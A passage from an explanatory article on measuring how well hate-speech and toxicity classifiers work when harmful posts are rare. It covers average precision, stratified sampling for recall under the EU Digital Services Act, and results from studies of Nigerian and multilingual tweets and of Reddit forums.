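| Total | | 1,349 of 17,668 (7.6%) | 96,100 of 49.9 million (0.19%) |

This classifier's raw precision is 61% and its weighted precision is 38%. Adjusting only for the corpus's prevalence, while keeping the raw recall of 91.6% and the raw false positive rate of 7.6%, would give a precision of 2.3%, which is further from the truth than the raw 61%.

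Weighted recall is much less certain than weighted precision. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 20,000 labels, because the estimate depends heavily on the two positives in the bottom stratum. If the annotators find none there, the measured recall rises to 70%. If they find five and the classifier misses them all, it falls to 45%. Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error to about 5.5 points. For precision, the equal split has a standard error of about 3 points, half that of a random sample.

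Testing on a single held-out fifth of the labels instead of cross-validating would more than double these errors. About two times in three, that fifth would contain no positives from the bottom stratum, and the recall estimate would be near 70%.

Weighting by stratum also can't correct the estimate when the sample from a stratum happens to contain an unrepresentative mix of easy and hard kinds of harm. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) proposes weighting test results by predicted subgroups of the rare class, which can lower an overoptimistic score when the smaller subgroups are harder to detect. It is simpler to report recall separately for each kind of harm, such as threats or political hate, if each has enough positives.

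### Three test sets for the same classifiers

The Nigerian hate speech study shows how much the choice of test set matters in practice. Tonneau and colleagues trained 13 language models on the 4,012 tweets that they had selected by keyword and by active learning, and tested them on three sets:

- **Holdout:** a tenth of those 4,012 tweets, kept out of training. The team repeated the split ten times and averaged the results.
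- **Top-scored:** 2,000 tweets from a separate collection of 100 million, made up of 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models. Of the 1,965 with a majority label, half were hateful and 22% were offensive.
- **Random:** 30,000 tweets from the same separate collection, of which 49 were hateful.

The study measured average precision, which is calculated by ranking the posts by score, taking the precision of the list down to each positive, and averaging those values. If a list has three positives, at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the values are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 60%.

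| Model | Holdout | Top-scored | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the 13 models | 73.8% | 81.9% | 20.9% |
| BERTweet, built on English tweets | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| NaijaXLM-T, built on Nigerian tweets | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| mDeBERTaV3, a general multilingual model | 29.2% | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| XLM-T trained on US hate speech data | 84.2% (on its own dataset) | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |

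mDeBERTaV3 evidently learned nothing, since its three scores are close to the share of hateful tweets in each set, which is what a random order would get. It still reached almost 50% on the top-scored tweets. An average precision means little unless the report also gives the share of positives.

The model trained on US data performed as well as any other on held-out posts from its own dataset, but was nearly useless on random Nigerian tweets. One reason was that it gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", which includes a word spelt like an antisemitic slur.

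#### How much of the gap is prevalence?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual test sets overstate real performance at least twofold. They suggest that the rarity of hate may explain the gap, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. If 28% of the posts are hateful, about the share in the holdout, the average precision is about 84%. If 0.16% are hateful, it drops to about 9%, even though the classifier separates the two groups equally well in both cases.

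BERTweet fell from 83.6% to 34.0%, a smaller drop than this calculation predicts. The negatives in the random sample were presumably easier than those in the holdout, by enough to outweigh any extra difficulty in the positives. The gap therefore shows that a moderator using these models would see far more false alarms than the holdout results suggest, but not that the models became worse at telling hate from other speech.

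To separate these effects, a researcher could mix the holdout's hateful tweets into the random sample's negatives, weight them to make up 0.16% of the total, and recalculate average precision. The difference from the holdout would reflect the rarity of hate and the easier negatives, and any remaining difference from the random sample would reflect harder positives.

#### What 49 positives can show

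The random sample gives a realistic result but is too imprecise to rank the best models. BERTweet scores 34.0% ± 4.4 points and NaijaXLM-T scores 33.7% ± 4.5, both at 95% confidence. On the top-scored set, the margins are only 0.6 and 0.7 points. The models ranked similarly on all three sets, so the top-scored set is useful for comparing candidates. However, it can't reveal hate that every model missed, because it includes only tweets that at least one model scored highly.

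No cut-off gave the best model both a precision and a recall above 50%. Tonneau and colleagues therefore asked how many tweets moderators would have to review to find a given share of the hate:

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

Reviewing the top 1% of tweets by score would find 60% of the hateful ones. By the formula, about one in ten reviewed tweets would be hateful. There were 920,000 Nigerian tweets a day in 2023, so moderators would read about 9,200 a day, which the study describes as feasible for a small team. Reviewing the top 10% would find only 76% of the hateful tweets. The extra 82,800 tweets would include about 240 more hateful ones a day, or one in 350.

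These recall figures are also uncertain. Finding 60% of 49 tweets means finding about 29, and with so few positives the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 73%.

### Random tweets from other countries

The *HateDay* study, by an overlapping team, extended the random test to eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Average precision was 9.4% on random tweets and 40% on older academic datasets. The best model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same cut-off in any of the 12 samples. The highest F1 was 47%, for India.

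Prevalence accounts for some of this contrast too. About 31% of the posts in English academic datasets are hateful, compared with 0.4% of the English tweets in *HateDay*. Perspective scored 58.9% on the academic data and 10.1% on the random tweets. Those scores are about 2 and 25 times what a random ranking would get, so relative to chance, Perspective did better on the random tweets. Neither the raw scores nor these ratios fairly measure how much harder the random tweets are.

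Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators were significantly more likely to have disagreed about hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores than about those within it, so some of the hate the classifier missed was also hard for people to label. Disputed labels would have lowered recall somewhat even for a classifier that made no errors of its own.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using tweets from the same day, languages and countries. For each of the 12 groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes), or 540,000 in total. Under Twitter's own definition, 0.29% of the random tweets were hateful on average across the languages.

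Perspective was the best available classifier for every language, with an average precision that ranged from 2% (Turkish) to 31% (French) and had a mean of 15%. Ranking again worked better than automatic removal would have. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5%, which explains the high false positive rate there.

The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had high recall but very low precision, though newer models may do better. They prompted it only for a yes or no, so the test didn't measure how well it would have ranked the tweets.

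The German results show how much measured performance depends on the definition of hate. The best average precision for German was 19.3% in *HateDay* and 12% in the follow-up. Political hate made up as much as 66% of German hate in *HateDay*, but Twitter's definition covered only groups defined by characteristics such as race or religion. Reclassifying the political posts as not hateful made positives rarer, which by itself lowers average precision.

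Smaller random tests often contain too few harmful posts to give precise estimates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxic discussion about AI, compared its detector with human labels on a general sample. The detector flagged 3.1% of posts, while people marked 1.8%, which was only seven posts, so the corrected estimates have wide intervals.

### Recall under the Digital Services Act

A platform can measure recall with fewer labels by stratifying the test sample. Wei and colleagues developed their version of this method for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, standard rules for reporting this accuracy have applied since 1 July 2025.

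Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is almost useless for evaluating a classifier of rare content. The classifier in the running example is 99.7% accurate, while a program that flags nothing would be 99.8% accurate.

Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring both precision and recall. False positives lower precision and restrict people's freedom of expression, while missed posts lower recall and leave illegal or discriminatory content online, so the two measures correspond to rights that the law has to balance. Wei and colleagues also warn that platforms could otherwise choose whichever measure makes them look best.

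Their method works in three steps:

1. Label a random sample of the flagged posts to estimate precision. Multiplying it by the number of flagged posts gives the number of true positives, TP.
2. Label a stratified sample of the unflagged posts to estimate the number of positives that the system missed, FN.
3. Calculate recall as TP / (TP + FN).

The first step is cheap. The running example's classifier flags about 155,000 posts, and 500 random labels from them would measure its precision to within about 4 points. The second step is expensive because missed positives are rare. If a share *p* of the unflagged posts is positive, estimating *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes

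*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

random labels.

| Positives among the posts sampled | Random labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 865 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |
| 0.083% (running example, unflagged posts) | about 115,000 |

#### The simulation

In their simulation with news-site comments, described earlier, Wei and colleagues tested a filter of only ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, even though it removed only 33% of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments (its recall).

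By the formula, it would take about 2,250 random labels to estimate the share of toxic comments among the rest (4.1%) to within 20% of its true value, which gives an interval for recall of 28.9% to 37.9%. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by anywhere from zero to half, depending on the design.

A simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reached a similar result with a different kind of text. It drew 60 observations from each of ten strata, weighted the results, and repeated this 1,000 times. The variance of the estimated recall was almost three times smaller than with random sampling, while the variance of the estimated precision fell less.

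#### Six Reddit forums

Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks in Reddit comments from December 2022. They divided each forum's visible comments into eight equal groups by score and labelled 50 from each group. The table shows how many labels each design would need to estimate the rate of attacks to within 20%.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Random labels | Stratified labels | Estimated recall |
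| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper limits, because the team had no complete record of the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators remove many comments for being off topic. The figures also combine automatic and manual removals, whereas the Act requires figures only for automated tools.

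The paper's intervals for recall look far too narrow. For r/legaladvice, it gives 81% to 86%, based on 400 labels, six of them (1.5%) for attacks. By the paper's own calculation, estimating the rate of attacks to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels. With 400, the margin is roughly 70%, and recall could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

The savings are also too small to make recall easy to estimate precisely for very rare content. In the running example, dividing the unflagged posts into the original four strata and using Neyman allocation would cut the labels needed by 30%, from about 115,000 to 81,000. That reduction is in line with the Reddit results, but 81,000 labels is still four times the budget. A project with 20,000 labels will have to accept a wide interval or use a scoring model that leaves fewer positives in the bottom stratum.

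### Strata from a second model

The strata in a test sample shouldn't depend only on the classifier being tested. Wei and colleagues tested the keyword filter in their simulation but formed the strata with a separate language model they had trained on other comments from the same source.

If a project forms the strata from the scores of the classifier it is testing, a coded threat that the classifier confidently scores as harmless falls in the lowest stratum, where each post has the smallest chance of selection. The test is then least likely to include the mistakes it is meant to find. The weighted estimate of recall is still right on average, but many samples will contain none of these threats and overstate recall, while a few will contain one with a very large weight and understate it.

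*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) checked for hidden errors of this kind. A language model had labelled conversations between software developers, and a second program had flagged the labels most likely to be wrong. To find errors that program had missed, the researchers sampled 5,000 of the 122,883 unflagged conversations. The model had called 4,800 of these non-toxic and 200 toxic, so the sample could reveal mistakes in both directions. However, the 4,800 came from a single large group, so finding a rare toxic conversation in it depended on luck. A second model's score could have divided that group further.

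A related problem in the running example is that the new classifier probably shares some blind spots with the scoring model, which selected its training posts. For a new test sample, the project could use a different model to divide the bottom 90%. Suppose that the 450,000 posts this model scores highest contain half of the stratum's 18,000 positives. Then 2% of those posts would be positive, and labelling 1,000 of them would find about 20 positives. Labelling 1,000 posts from across the whole bottom stratum would find 0.4 on average.

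### What the documentation must state

Other researchers can reweight a test set only if its documentation records how each post was selected. In the Nigerian study, for instance, the active learning batches contained more hate than the sampling described in the main text could have produced. According to the appendix, this was because the team drew equal numbers of tweets from five bands of rank, the first covering the top 1,000 tweets and the last covering ranks 1 million to 10 million. In the final rounds, the team drew 20 tweets per band, so a tweet had a 1 in 50 chance of selection in the first band and a 1 in 450,000 chance in the last.

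| What to state | Entry for the running example |
| --- | --- |
| The frame: the posts that could have entered the sample | 50 million posts, with their source, dates and languages, and the rules for removing duplicates or capping authors |
| The scoring model and its version | A small classifier, then a large language model for the top 30%, with model files or dated versions, the prompt and the scoring date |
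| The strata | Top 0.1%, next 0.9%, next 9% and bottom 90%, with the cut-off scores and the number of posts in each |
| The inclusion probabilities | 1 in 10, 1 in 90, 1 in 900 and 1 in 9,000, stored with each post, and a mark on any post added by hand, which has none |
| Which split is random, and from what | No split is a random sample of the corpus. The five cross-validation parts are random within each stratum |
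| The results by stratum | Positives, flagged positives and flagged negatives in each stratum, with raw and weighted totals |

A test set can be called random and still be enriched, because a random tenth of an enriched dataset has the same excess of positives as the rest. In the 2026 Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues avoid this confusion by stating that they sampled only original tweets, collected about ten minutes after posting, and by specifying which analyses use the random tweets and which use those drawn by engagement. They also explain that prevalence in their data is 0.29% if every language counts equally and 0.23% if each counts in proportion to its number of tweets.

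Outsiders need this kind of detail to check published moderation figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports under the EU's standard templates, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Figures reported on a common template still aren't comparable if platforms fill it in differently.
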